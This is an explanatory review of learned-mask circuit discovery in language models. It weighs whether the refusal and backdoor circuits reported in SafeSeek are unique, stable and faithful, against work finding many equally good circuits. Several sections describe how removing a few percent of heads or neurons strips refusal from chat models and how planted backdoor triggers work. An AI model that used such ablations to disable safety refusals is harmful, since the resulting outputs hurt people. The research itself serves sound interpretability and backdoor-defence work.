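# Are safety circuits found by learned masks unique, stable and faithful?

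## How a learned mask selects a circuit and how circuits are compared

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by finding the internal parts that produce it. A circuit is a small set of parts that together produce one behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name or declining to help with a weapon. Researchers traced the first circuits in language models largely by hand, but have since automated much of the search. One automated method trains a learned mask, which is a set of on/off switches over the parts of an already trained model. Gradient descent, the same stepwise error reduction used to train the model, adjusts the switches until few remain on and the model still produces the behaviour.

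*SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used learned masks to search two chat models of eight billion parameters for the circuits behind refusal, which is declining harmful requests, and behind backdoors, which are behaviours that someone plants in a model during training and a trigger later activates. A developer could use such a circuit to protect refusal during further training or to remove a backdoor. How far to trust the circuit depends on whether a different one would have passed the same tests (uniqueness), whether a second search would return the same one (stability), and whether it behaves as the whole model does (faithfulness). A circuit can do well on one of these and badly on another.

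### The model as a graph

A transformer, the architecture of most language models, works in layers. Each layer holds attention heads, which move information between word positions, and an MLP block (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that transforms the information at each position. Every head and block reads from a running total, the residual stream, and adds its own output to it. The input to any part is therefore the sum of the outputs of all earlier parts. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write this as

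y_i = f_i(y_0 + y_1 + … + y_(i−1)),

where y_0 is the embedded text and f_i is the i-th part. A sum comes apart into its terms, so each term can count as a separate connection: the edge from part j to part i carries y_j into f_i. GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 12 layers of 12 heads on which much of this literature rests, has 32,491 edges by the count of Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. CodeLlama-13B, a larger model that writes code, has about 3.9 million.

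A component is any part of this graph that a method can switch off, whether a single weight, a neuron, a head, a layer or an edge. The circuit is the subset of components that the method keeps, and its density is the fraction kept. Papers more often report "sparsity", which is confusing because it can mean either the fraction kept or the fraction removed. *SafeSeek* uses it both ways, reporting 0.42% sparsity for a backdoor circuit that contains 0.42% of the neurons and 98.3% sparsity for another that contains 1.7%.

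GPT-2 small has 2^32,491 possible edge circuits, too many to test individually, so every discovery method uses a shortcut to search them.

### The IOI task and the kinds of ablation

Most comparisons of these shortcuts use one small task, which *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) called indirect object identification, or IOI. The paper tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". The usual measure is the logit difference, the model's raw score for "Mary" minus its raw score for "John". It averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the model preferred the right name 99.3% of the time.

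The hand-traced circuit has 26 attention heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the name movers, copies the remaining name. The circuit preserved 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it was switched off.

Switching off a head means replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. Wang and colleagues objected that zero is an arbitrary value, since later parts of the model may rely on a head's average output as a constant offset. They used mean ablation, which substitutes the head's average over a set of reference sentences. This erases whatever varies between those sentences (which name it is) but keeps whatever they share (that a name comes next). Interchange ablation substitutes the value that the component takes on one particular altered input. Hanna and colleagues,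 for example, change the second "John" to "Sally", after which the model assigns John and Mary about equal probability. A fourth method, now less common, injects random noise.

The choice of ablation changes what a circuit has to do. Under interchange ablation, the ablated parts still supply grammar and topic, so the circuit only has to carry the difference between the two prompts. Under zero ablation, the circuit must work without the ablated parts. In *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) found that interchange barely changes the direction of the signal along an edge on IOI. The signals before and after had an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.597 when the replacement came from an unrelated sentence. They conclude that only zero ablation tests a circuit strictly. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for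 Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) prefer interchange, arguing that zeros and averages push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

Both points are right, so a score means little without its ablation method. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, list six choices that define an ablation, including whether to ablate the circuit or its complement (the rest of the model). They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices. *SafeSeek* multiplies masked components by zero, so it tests its refusal and backdoor circuits without any contribution from components outside them.

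### Training the mask

The procedure in *SafeSeek* is a clean example of mask learning. Yu and colleagues freeze the model's weights and attach one trainable number z to each component. A sigmoid function turns it into a value between 0 and 1,

m = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and the method multiplies the component's output by m. They start every z high, so that m is close to 1 and the masked model begins as a copy of the full one.

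A switch at 0.3 is neither on nor off. If training ended with many such values, rounding them would produce a network that nobody had trained or tested. The method therefore also rounds during training, using 1 wherever m exceeds 0.5 and 0 elsewhere. But a step function is flat almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and gradient descent can't use it to update z. The usual remedy is the straight-through estimator, which uses the rounded value on the forward pass but treats the rounding as having a slope of 1 on the backward pass, so the gradient still reaches z.

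The quantity that training reduces has two terms:

loss = KL(full model ‖ masked model) + λ · Σ m.

The fidelity term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the masked model's predicted probabilities are from the full model's and is zero when they agree. The other term, a sparsity penalty, is the sum of all the switches multiplied by a constant λ that the researcher picks. Turning off one component lowers the penalty by about λ, so a component stays on, roughly, only if losing it would raise the divergence by more than λ. A larger λ therefore gives a smaller circuit. When training ends, the circuit consists of the components whose switches round to 1, and flipping every switch gives the complement.

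Yu and colleagues trained their masks on 100 examples for 100 passes. In a backdoored model, they also tried leaving out the hard threshold and its straight-through gradient. The attack success rate, here the share of trigger-bearing inputs that set off the backdoor, was zero, but only because the mask had severely damaged the whole model. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 72.0% to zero, and accuracy on the multiple-choice test MMLU fell from 67.2% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing.

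The safety experiments extended the procedure to train two masks together. For a backdoor, one mask should leave a large clean model that behaves normally even when the trigger is present. The other should leave a small circuit that produces the planted output on triggered inputs and departs from the model's normal answer on ordinary ones. Training adds an extra penalty for every component that both masks keep. This penalty may partly explain a small overlap between the clean model and the backdoor circuit, so the overlap is weaker evidence of a natural separation than it may look.

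Other methods vary this procedure. DiscoGP (Yu et al., 2024) adds random noise to each switch before the sigmoid (the "Gumbel-sigmoid"), so every training step uses a slightly different circuit. With this noise, a switch whose trainable number is l comes on with probability sigmoid(l). The average of those probabilities is the expected density, which DiscoGP penalises directly. It also adds a third term to the loss that pushes the complement's answers towards random guessing. Edge Pruning (Bhaskar et al.) puts its switches on edges, and each switch z blends the normal signal y with the signal ỹ from an altered input as z·y + (1−z)·ỹ. It adjusts its penalty during training to approach a target density, then sets the final cut-off, usually between 0.2 and 0.8, so that the share of surviving edges matches the average of the switches.

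All of these methods keep the weights fixed and fit only the choice of components. That choice still allows a lot of freedom, because pruning researchers have found masks that make even an untrained network perform a task.

### Greedy removal and attribution scores

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, needs no training. It starts at the model's output and works backwards. At each part of the model, it ablates the incoming edges one at a time and permanently deletes an edge if ablating it increases the divergence from the full model by less than a threshold τ. Each decision depends on the deletions before it, so the order of testing can affect the result, as it did in one of their experiments. On a task of completing a year with a later one, ACDC kept 68 of GPT-2 small's roughly 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

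Testing edges one at a time is slow. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, replaced the test with an estimate. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores each edge by multiplying the change in its signal between the normal and the altered input by the slope of the loss with respect to that signal. Scoring every edge takes only two forward passes and one backward pass, and the researcher keeps the top k edges. The estimate is crude, and on one task the scores explained only about a quarter of the variation in true ablation effects (R² = 0.27), though EAP still recovered known circuits better than ACDC on average. EAP also misses an edge's effect when the slope is zero at the normal input. EAP-IG, a refinement by Hanna and colleagues, can detect such effects because it averages the slope over several points (they use five) on the straight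 line between the altered and the normal input.

A learned mask differs from both in judging components jointly, since the fidelity term depends on all the switches at once. Its speed relative to theirs depends on the amount of data. Bhaskar and colleagues tested the methods on 200 IOI examples, with each keeping about 3.4% of edges. EAP took 21 seconds and reached a divergence of 3.47, Edge Pruning took 46 minutes and reached 0.25, and ACDC took over five hours and reached 0.92. With 100,000 examples, Edge Pruning was faster than EAP, taking 51 minutes compared with 3.4 hours. These figures come from the inventors of Edge Pruning, and rankings vary with the benchmark. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that EAP-IG generally does best among automated methods on MIB, a shared benchmark for interpretability.

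### What a circuit can have and lack

A toy model shows how a circuit can have some of these properties without the others. Suppose a chat model has two parallel paths, A and B, that both react to alarming words such as "kill", and either path alone is enough to trigger a refusal. A third path, C, detects harmless contexts and cancels the refusal, so the model does explain how to kill a frozen computer process. Four possible circuits give the following results under zero ablation.

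| Circuit | Sufficient: refuses harmful requests on its own | Necessary: refusal disappears when it is removed | Faithful: also answers where the full model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | no |
| A and C | yes | no | yes |
| A and B | yes | yes | no |
| A, B and C | yes | yes | yes |

Path A alone looks excellent if all the test prompts are harmful, but it would also refuse the computer question. Much of the literature calls a circuit faithful when it matches the model on the task's inputs, which in this example shows only sufficiency. A stricter definition also requires the circuit to match the model when the behaviour is absent. This matters a good deal for refusal, because a circuit that refuses everything has a perfect safety score.

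A circuit is unique when no substantially different circuit passes the same tests, so uniqueness depends on the tests. If the only test is sufficiency, A and B both pass, although they do not overlap. If faithfulness is also required, A with C and B with C both pass. A single circuit remains only when necessity is required too, and it is larger than the others. A sparsity penalty, however, favors smaller circuits.

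Real models contain such spare paths. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name-mover heads at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, which they called backup name movers, took over the copying. They proposed a stricter test called completeness, which requires the circuit and the full model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. Their own circuit passed for random subsets but failed for subsets they had chosen by searching for ones that would break it.

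*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) treats a circuit as a combination of AND gates, which need every input, OR gates, which need only one, and ADDER gates, which sum their inputs. The smallest circuit that reproduces the model's output then contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates and any one edge from each OR gate. So a model with ten two-input OR gates has 2^10 = 1,024 smallest circuits that reproduce its output.

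The discovery methods differ in how they handle paths A and B. ACDC ablates A and deletes it because B still produces the refusal. It then ablates B and keeps it because the refusal disappears. EAP scores both near zero, since neither matters while the other is active, and may drop both. In mask training, the sparsity penalty lowers both switches until one falls below 0.5, and the fidelity term then keeps the other above it. Noise or data order can determine which path is dropped.

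Stability is a property of the method. A stable method returns nearly the same circuit when the random seed, the settings or the data change. In the toy model, ACDC with a fixed testing order would keep B every time, so it would be perfectly stable there, but this doesn't show that the circuit is unique. Instability is slightly more informative, because if repeated runs return different circuits and all of them pass the tests, the circuit is not unique under those tests. If some of them fail, the optimiser may simply be unreliable.

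### Measuring overlap

The standard measure of agreement between two circuits is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index:

J = (components in both) / (components in either).

The Jaccard similarity J is 1 for identical circuits and 0 for disjoint ones. Two circuits of equal size share a fraction 2J/(1+J) of their members, so they share half when J is only 0.33. The 0.5 to 0.7 that Bhaskar and colleagues found between random seeds corresponds to 67% to 82% shared edges. J cannot reach 1 when the circuits differ in size. For example, a circuit of 100 edges that lies wholly inside one of 200 scores 0.5. A low J between circuits trained with different λ can therefore reflect a difference in size as well as in content.

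A low J means little until one knows what chance would give. Pick two circuits at random from N components, each with density d. They share about d²N components, and (2d − d²)N belong to at least one of them, so the expected overlap is

d² / (2d − d²) = d / (2 − d).

The J expected by chance is 0.015 at a density of 3% and 0.33 at 50%. Correcting for it can change a conclusion. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained two IOI circuits with a penalty on shared edges and obtained J = 0.041, which they describe as close to chance. The circuits have 1,158 and 1,289 of GPT-2 small's edges and share 96. Random circuits of those sizes would share about 46, for a J of 0.019. The overlap is still very small, but it is about twice the chance level despite the penalty. The formula for chance overlap also assumes that every component is equally likely to be picked. If all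 circuits for a task favour certain layers, chance overlap is higher.

A low J can still reflect far more overlap than chance. Bhaskar and colleagues compared CodeLlama-13B circuits for two styles of prompt on the same logic task. The circuits have 1,041 and 1,464 edges and share 653, so J is only 0.35, but random circuits of the same sizes, drawn from 3.9 million edges, would share less than one edge on average.

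Some studies report the joint intersection of many runs, meaning the components that appear in every one. This intersection tends to shrink as runs are added, even if the method is fairly consistent. Suppose a method always draws on the same 1,000 edges and keeps each with probability 0.9. Any two runs would overlap at about 0.82, but a given edge would appear in all of 20 runs with probability 0.9^20, or 12%, so the joint overlap would be only 0.12. The union also grows with more runs. An edge that appears in only 5% of runs has a 64% chance of appearing at least once in 20.

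Chen, Jin and colleagues ran DiscoGP on IOI from 20 random starting points. Twenty edges appeared in every circuit and 6,560 in at least one, a joint overlap of 0.30%. Twenty random circuits with the same average density, 3.04%, would have no edge common to all and a union of about 15,000 edges, so the runs agree far more than random circuits would. The joint overlap doesn't show how much any two runs agree, which requires pairwise overlaps or a count of how often each component appears.

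## The view that a learned mask finds the model's safety circuit

Removing 0.42% of the neurons from a backdoored copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model made by Meta, cut the trigger's success rate on unseen data from 100% to 0.4%. The model's scores on tests of general ability barely changed. If the backdoor were spread evenly across the network, deleting so few neurons should have removed very little of it. Yu and colleagues, who presented this result at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, conclude that the mask found a real and separate part of the model, and they draw the same conclusion about refusal. They write that both behaviours are "governed by highly sparse, specialized circuits" distinct from the ones behind general ability.

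### Two masks with opposite jobs

For backdoors, Yu and colleagues put switches on single neurons in both the attention and the MLP blocks. For refusal, they put them on whole attention heads and single MLP neurons. They avoid switches on single weights or whole layers because they want circuits that people can interpret.

For a backdoor, the clean mask (which leaves the large model) and the backdoor mask (which leaves the small circuit) each have their own loss. Call G(x) the backdoored model's answer to an ordinary prompt x, x+t the same prompt with the trigger, y the planted output, and ℓ(a, b) the difference between two outputs. With equal weights on its two terms, the clean mask minimises

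ℓ(clean(x), G(x)) + ℓ(clean(x+t), G(x)).

Both terms have the same target, which is the answer the model gives when there is no trigger. The backdoor mask minimises

ℓ(circuit(x+t), y) − ℓ(circuit(x), G(x)).

The minus sign in the loss partly explains why the circuit is inactive on ordinary prompts, which the paper counts as evidence of a clean separation.

A further term controls size and overlap. For a component whose switch has value c in the clean mask and b in the backdoor mask, it adds

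c·b + 0.5·(1 − c) + 5·b.

The training loss includes a penalty for each component, which is 0 if only the clean mask keeps it, 0.5 if neither mask does, 5.5 if only the backdoor mask does, and 6 if both do. So training leaves a component in the clean model and out of the circuit unless a different assignment lowers the other losses by more than the penalty it adds. These penalties reflect the weights used in the neuron-level backdoor experiments, and the researchers chose other weights for other component types and for refusal.

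In the refusal experiments, one mask leaves a large model that no longer refuses, and the other leaves a small circuit that still refuses. The stated goals cover only harmful requests, so the circuit can meet them without answering harmless ones.

### Results on planted backdoors

Yu and colleagues planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning each model on 1,000 examples, a tenth of which contained the trigger. One trigger was a nonsense phrase that made the model refuse ordinary requests. Another was a two-letter string that made it comply with harmful ones. The third was a verse style, which made the model mislabel news items rewritten that way.

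The researchers took the 100 examples for mask training from the dataset used to plant the backdoor, and also tested the result on a different dataset. For the refusal backdoor, for example, they trained the mask on general instructions and tested the result on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | Trigger success on the unseen dataset | MMLU accuracy |
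|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42% | 100% → 0.4% | 68.8% → 67.2% |
| Llama, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 96.1% → 5.5% | 69.4% → 67.9% |
| Llama, wrong label | 0.14% | 100% → 30.1% | 69.7% → 66.4% |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18% | 99.6% → 5.5% | 75.5% → 75.7% |
| Qwen, harmful compliance | 0.13% | 89.5% → 6.3% | 76.1% → 74.6% |
| Qwen, wrong label | 0.08% | 100% → 6.6% | 77.2% → 76.3% |

Since a broken model also has a low success rate, the repaired model's answers are better evidence. The paper scores answers with ROUGE, which measures how much of their wording matches a reference answer. For Llama's refusal backdoor, the removal raised the score on triggered prompts from 2.9% to 52.7%, compared with 50.1% for the original model before the backdoor was planted. On the unseen dataset, the score rose from 3.5% to 45.5%, compared with 44.9% for the original model. The repaired model therefore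 answered triggered prompts about as well as a model that never had the backdoor, which is the most convincing result in the paper.

The claim that the repaired model keeps over 99% of its general ability also holds, at least on average. GSM8K accuracy went from 72.5% to 72.0%, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, went from 56.6% to 57.0%. The MMLU loss of 1.6 points is small but larger than the reported error of about half a point. However, the headline case is the best of the six, and the verse trigger still worked on 30.1% of unseen items in Llama.

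With only a small circuit of 1.7% of its neurons switched on, Llama still gave the planted output on every triggered prompt and almost never gave it on ordinary ones. This circuit was a different, larger set of neurons than the 0.42% removed.

### Results on refusal

Unmodified Llama gave harmful answers to 0.8% of the harmful requests in the dataset used for the search. Removing 3.03% of its attention heads and 0.79% of its MLP neurons raised this attack success rate to 96.9%. On AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks for AI agents that the search did not use, the rate rose from 7.9% to 81.5%. Qwen's rate rose from 0.3% to 99.2% on the search dataset and from 6.3% to 94.2% on AgentHarm. A classifier, Llama-Guard-3-8B, judged the answers.

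These small fractions still include many components. Llama has 1,024 attention heads, so 3.03% is 31 heads, and 0.79% of its MLP neurons is about 3,600 if each hidden unit counts as one neuron. That list is too long for anyone to work out how refusal works just by reading it.

Refusal is also less cleanly separated from general ability than the backdoors are. Llama lost 5.5 points on MMLU and 2.9 on GSM8K, and Qwen's MMLU score fell from 77.1% to 74.9%. One possible reason is that a short fine-tuning run created the backdoors, whereas refusal came from a much longer training process that also shaped many other behaviours.

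When Yu and colleagues kept only the refusal circuit of Llama, 0.32% of heads and 1.38% of neurons, the attack success rate was 0% on both datasets. Qwen's circuit was larger, with 0.87% of heads and 9.1% of neurons, and its attack success rates were 2.3% and 7.8%. Yu and colleagues interpret these figures as near-perfect refusal. But the attack success rate counts only harmful answers, so a circuit that produced gibberish would also score 0%.

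### From location to mechanism

The case for the view combines five premises:

1. The circuit is sparse, usually a few percent of the components or less.
2. It is sufficient, because it produces the behaviour when everything else is off.
3. It is necessary, because the behaviour disappears without it.
4. It transfers to data that the search did not use.
5. It is separable, because the rest of the model keeps its general ability.

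The conclusion is that this circuit is the mechanism by which the model refuses or carries out its backdoor. The premises make a stronger case together than any does alone, because each rules out a different alternative explanation. If the mask had combined parts that the model never uses for refusal into a working subnetwork, removing those parts should make no difference. If the mask had fitted quirks of the 100 training prompts, it should fail on AgentHarm. If removing the circuit had damaged the model in general, MMLU scores should have dropped sharply too.

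The masks are trained for both sufficiency and necessity, so they are expected to show both on the training prompts. It is more informative that so few components are enough and that the effects carry over to other datasets. Work from outside the original group gives some support for this transfer. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) adapted the masks to repair safety classifiers and found that the repair also worked on datasets not used in the search.

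The necessity result also supports the view by limiting what rival circuits could exist. Suppose that adding components to a circuit can never undo a behaviour. Then if removing the circuit the mask found abolishes refusal, the remaining components cannot contain a working refusal circuit, so every rival must share at least one component with the one the mask found. This argument depends on whether the supposition is true.

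Other groups reach similar conclusions without learned masks. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) ranks heads and neurons by attribution score and sets the highest-ranked ones to zero while GCG, an automated attack, searches for text that defeats the model's refusals. Removing 1% of the circuit's components cut the share of safe responses in LLaMA3 from 75% to 2%. The paper concludes that such components are not redundant and form the "structural backbone of safety alignment". Results across the six models vary more than this wording suggests. In LLaMA2, removing 1% cut the share only from 54% to 40%, and removing 5% still left it at 16%. In Guanaco, the share rose at first, from 3% to 9%.

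Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) build a safeguard on the same idea in *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*. When models trained on data they had generated themselves, their refusal rates fell from 96–99% to about 70–75% over 500 training steps. To counter this, the method keeps a "safety circuit" of under 2% of the model's features close to its original activity while the rest of the model changes. Liu, Fu and Ho traced the circuit on three sets of harmful prompts, kept only the features found in all three, and checked their effect on a fourth set, to avoid a circuit that merely reflects one dataset's vocabulary.

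### Why train a mask instead of scoring the parts

Most earlier work identified safety components by scoring them. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) scored each head by how much ablating it lowered the probability of refusal, then assembled a group of heads by greedy search. They reported large effects from changing 0.006% of the parameters, where earlier studies had needed about 5%. Other researchers scored neurons by comparing their activity in models with and without safety training, or by how much more often they fired on harmful requests than on harmless ones.

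Yu and colleagues object that such metrics are heuristic and specific to one domain, and therefore unreliable elsewhere. A score for attention heads does not measure neurons, and a score built around refusal may not work for a backdoor. With a mask, the researcher specifies the behaviour in the loss and can use the same procedure for any type of component.

Another reason for this view is technical: a mask evaluates components jointly, while a score evaluates them one at a time. This matters when components interact, as redundant refusal paths do. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) offers evidence that such interactions affect refusal. It describes copying weights from safety-trained models into their counterparts without safety training. MLP weights restored at least 2.7 times as much refusal of malicious prompts as attention weights did. But adding another safety-trained MLP block sometimes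 reduced refusal, an interaction that ranking blocks by their individual effects would miss.

The usual scores also identify only the components behind a single generated token, while a mask can be trained on a whole response, as Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *SafeEvo*. Training on the whole response seems right for backdoors and refusals that unfold over several sentences, though a refusal's first few words may determine most of what follows.

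*SafeSeek* describes the rival scores in its appendix but gives no results for them on its own tasks, so the direct comparisons come from other papers. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* trained a mask over the features of sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that break a model's internal activity into more interpretable pieces. The masks found smaller circuits than a cut-off on attribution scores did, and these circuits recovered more of the model's logit difference. Together with the Edge Pruning results on IOI, this is decent evidence that optimisation finds better-performing circuits. It doesn't show that the circuits are closer to the mechanism, because a method that searches harder for any set that passes the test will also score better.

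Researchers had used learned masks to study safety before 2026. In *Circuit Discovery Helps To Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues combined attribution scores with subnetwork probing, an earlier form of mask learning. They looked for the circuits through which Llama-2-7B-chat complies with jailbreak prompts, which are written to get around refusal.

### The premises in dispute

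Sparsity is the least contested premise, although *TraceRouter* rejects what it calls the "locality hypothesis" and treats harmful content as the product of circuits distributed across layers. That criticism applies mainly to defences that suppress isolated neurons or features, since a circuit can contain 1% of a model's components and still run through every layer.

It is more doubtful that sufficiency and necessity belong to the same circuit. The argument requires one set of components with both properties, but Yu and colleagues measured each property on a different set. They also report no control that removes a random set of the same size. *SafeEvo* reports this control for its own refusal circuits, and removing random sets had a much smaller effect than removing the circuits.

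Separability is well supported for the backdoors but less so for refusal, given the 5.5-point loss on MMLU. The error margins on the benchmark scores are consistent with sampling error from a limited number of test questions. An accuracy of 72% on 500 questions has a standard error of 2.0 points, the same margin reported for most of Llama's GSM8K scores. The repaired model in the headline result has a margin of 4.5 points, which corresponds to about 100 questions, so its GSM8K score of 72.0% is compatible with a real loss of several points.

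Those margins don't measure how much the circuit itself would vary. Neither the paper nor its appendices report repeating any mask search with a different random seed, although one search takes only about 30 minutes. Every switch also started at 0.55, just above the cut-off of 0.5, so small differences early in training could plausibly push a component's switch to either side of the cut-off.

The conclusion refers to *the* mechanism, so it requires a sixth premise that the paper never tests, namely that no substantially different circuit would have passed. The argument from necessity would at least show that rival circuits must overlap, but it assumes that adding parts never undoes a behaviour, and the safety-trained blocks that reduced refusal are a counterexample. *SafeEvo*, which shares two authors with *SafeSeek*, found that independent searches of the same model returned refusal circuits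 with an average overlap of only 0.26, and it describes the circuits as not unique.

Eswar, Seth and colleagues (2026) also dispute this premise in *Faithfulness to Refusal*. They made models refuse more by setting selected rows of their weight matrices to zero. Two attribution methods chose largely different rows, yet zeroing either set installed refusal, while zeroing random rows from the same layers did not. Because these edits create new refusals, they are only indirect evidence about the circuit behind a model's existing ones. But they do show that a set of components can work on held-out prompts, and do far better than a random set, without being the only set that works.

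## The view that each mask finds one of many equally good circuits

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), Chen and colleagues tested the missing premise, uniqueness. They studied small language tasks in GPT-2 small, not refusal. On every task, they found a second circuit when they penalised reuse of the first. They conclude that each discovered circuit is "one valid realisation among many" and that researchers should stop treating it as the mechanism behind a task.

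They reject the assumption that each ability of a model is located in one privileged part of it, which they call the Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis. They argue that the field's benchmarks build this assumption in. Some score a method by how much of a known circuit it recovers, and others reward the smallest circuit that still works.

### A penalty on reusing edges

The method extends DiscoGP, the mask-learning procedure of Yu and colleagues, in which the switch for edge e comes on with probability σ(l_e), the sigmoid of its trainable number. The first search is an ordinary one. Each later search minimises

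loss = fidelity + λ_s · sparsity + λ_c · completeness + λ_o · overlap,

where the four terms are:

- fidelity = −Σ log p_circuit(ŷ), summed over the training prompts, where ŷ is the full model's own answer
- sparsity = (1/n) Σ σ(l_e), summed over all n edges
- completeness = −Σ Σ (1/K) log p_complement(y_k), summed over the prompts and the K possible answers, which is lowest when the complement guesses evenly
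- overlap = (1/n) Σ σ(l_e), summed only over the edges that earlier circuits contain

The last term, which is new, discourages reusing edges but still allows it. When an edge's switch is certain to be on, this term and the sparsity term together add a penalty of λ_s/n if the edge is unused and (λ_s + λ_o)/n if it has already been used.

It is fair to search for a rival this way, because a circuit is unique only if it has no rival. But when circuits are found this way, their overlap is weak evidence of how much two ordinary searches would agree.

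### How different the circuits are

On IOI, the method produced the two circuits compared earlier. They have 1,158 and 1,289 edges and share 96, an overlap (IoU) of 4.1%. Both circuits rank the right name above the repeated one in every test sentence. Their complements do so in 46.2% and 45.8% of sentences, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

This overlap is about twice the chance level and more than seven standard deviations above it, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Over 90% of each circuit's edges are still absent from the other, which is what matters for uniqueness.

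The pair is also the least-overlapping one they found. In a separate series of 20 penalised IOI searches, the second circuit shares 213 edges with the first, an overlap of 12.9%. Random circuits of the same sizes would share about 27 edges.

The other tasks give similar results. Most are grammar tests from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical. In the Docstring task, the model predicts the next variable name in a Python function's documentation. In the table, the value before each arrow comes from 20 searches with different random starts, and the value after it comes from 20 searches with the overlap penalty.

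| Task | Accuracy of the penalised pair | Overlap of that pair | Overlap of a pair from random seeds alone | Edges in all 20 circuits | Edges in at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 100%, 100% | 4.1% | 18.5% | 20 → 11 | 6,560 → 7,382 |
| BLiMP | 96.8%, 92.6% | 5.1% | 26.4% | 50 → 37 | 4,858 → 5,289 |
| Pronoun gender | 96.0%, 95.3% | 6.2% | 21.0% | 21 → 15 | 4,758 → 5,791 |
| Pronoun number | 98.0%, 91.3% | 5.3% | 21.1% | 26 → 10 | 4,531 → 4,890 |
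| Determiner and noun | 100%, 96.2% | 5.8% | 22.8% | 17 → 17 | 3,134 → 3,440 |
| Docstring | 98.9%, 100% | 11.0% | 21.3% | 39 → 18 | 6,719 → 7,314 |

"Close to chance" describes the overlap less well on these tasks than on IOI. Penalised circuits for determiner–noun agreement contain 1.33% of edges on average, so chance overlap would be about 0.7%. The observed overlap is 5.8%, between eight and nine times as high. For Docstring, the observed overlap of 11.0% is about seven times chance.

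Over the 20 searches, the penalty lowered average accuracy by less than two points on every task. Chen and colleagues take the shrinking intersection as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core. The unions are evidence against this. The 20 unpenalised IOI circuits together cover less than half as many edges as random ones would, and each edge they cover appears in three circuits on average, compared with 1.3 for random circuits. Penalising reuse only lowers this average to 2.5, so the searches still keep selecting the same minority of edges.

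The intersection also levels off. In the penalised IOI series it falls from 918 edges to 213, 105 and 59 over the first four circuits, reaches 11 with the sixteenth, and stays there through the last four. Three random circuits of this size would have only about one edge in common. According to an appendix to the paper, the shared edges could be "highly robust or essentially indispensable components", which is hard to reconcile with the paper's main text.

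Some of the shared edges may serve every task. Yu and colleagues compared DiscoGP circuits for different grammar tasks and found overlaps of 15% to 21%. Circuits found for the same grammar task from different seeds overlap only slightly more, by 20% to 26%. This is some of the best evidence for the many-circuits view, since the difference should be larger if each circuit were specific to its task.

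Comparing nodes instead of edges doesn't reveal a common circuit either. The two IOI circuits overlap by 64% in their nodes, which are the MLP blocks and the inputs and outputs of attention heads. But the circuits use 68% and 73% of all nodes, and random selections of those sizes would overlap by 54%. Two papers give reasons for caution about what such circuits represent. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), circuits built from heads and MLP blocks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks whatever the task, and ablating one task's circuit damaged an unrelated task about as much as ablating the unrelated task's own circuit did. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), circuits found for one variant of a task often failed on other variants.

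Chen and colleagues repeated the 20 searches on Pythia-160M, another small language model, with similar results. But the IOI circuits there average only 80% accuracy, so they are weaker examples of equally good circuits. The paper also reports that ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning produce different circuits when the testing order, the names in the prompts or the loss changes.

### Why the complements fail

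We call the two IOI circuits A and B. The complement scores show that the model fails when A is removed. This is puzzling because B works alone, and the 1,193 edges that are in B but not in A remain.

One possible explanation is that both circuits need some of the 96 edges they share. Removing A would then break B as well, and the two would be less independent than their overlap suggests. The other is that the roughly 30,000 additional edges in A's complement may push the model toward the wrong answer, whereas they are inactive when B runs alone. The completeness term makes either outcome likely, because it rewards A for including any edge whose removal disrupts the rest of the model, whether or not that edge does anything specific to names.

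The two IOI circuits share 96 edges, so they don't contradict the argument that a necessary circuit must share a component with every rival. Based on that argument, those edges are a reasonable place to look for a common core.

### The three-edge circuit

Chen and colleagues did look for one. They intersected the IOI circuits from many searches and kept only the edges that lie on a path from the input to the output. A subgraph of 11 edges still scored above 90% with everything else set to zero. They then searched exhaustively within those 11 edges and found a circuit of three that scores 86.7%:

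1. from the input to the first MLP block
2. from that block to the value input of an attention head in the second-to-last layer (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero)
3. from that head to the output

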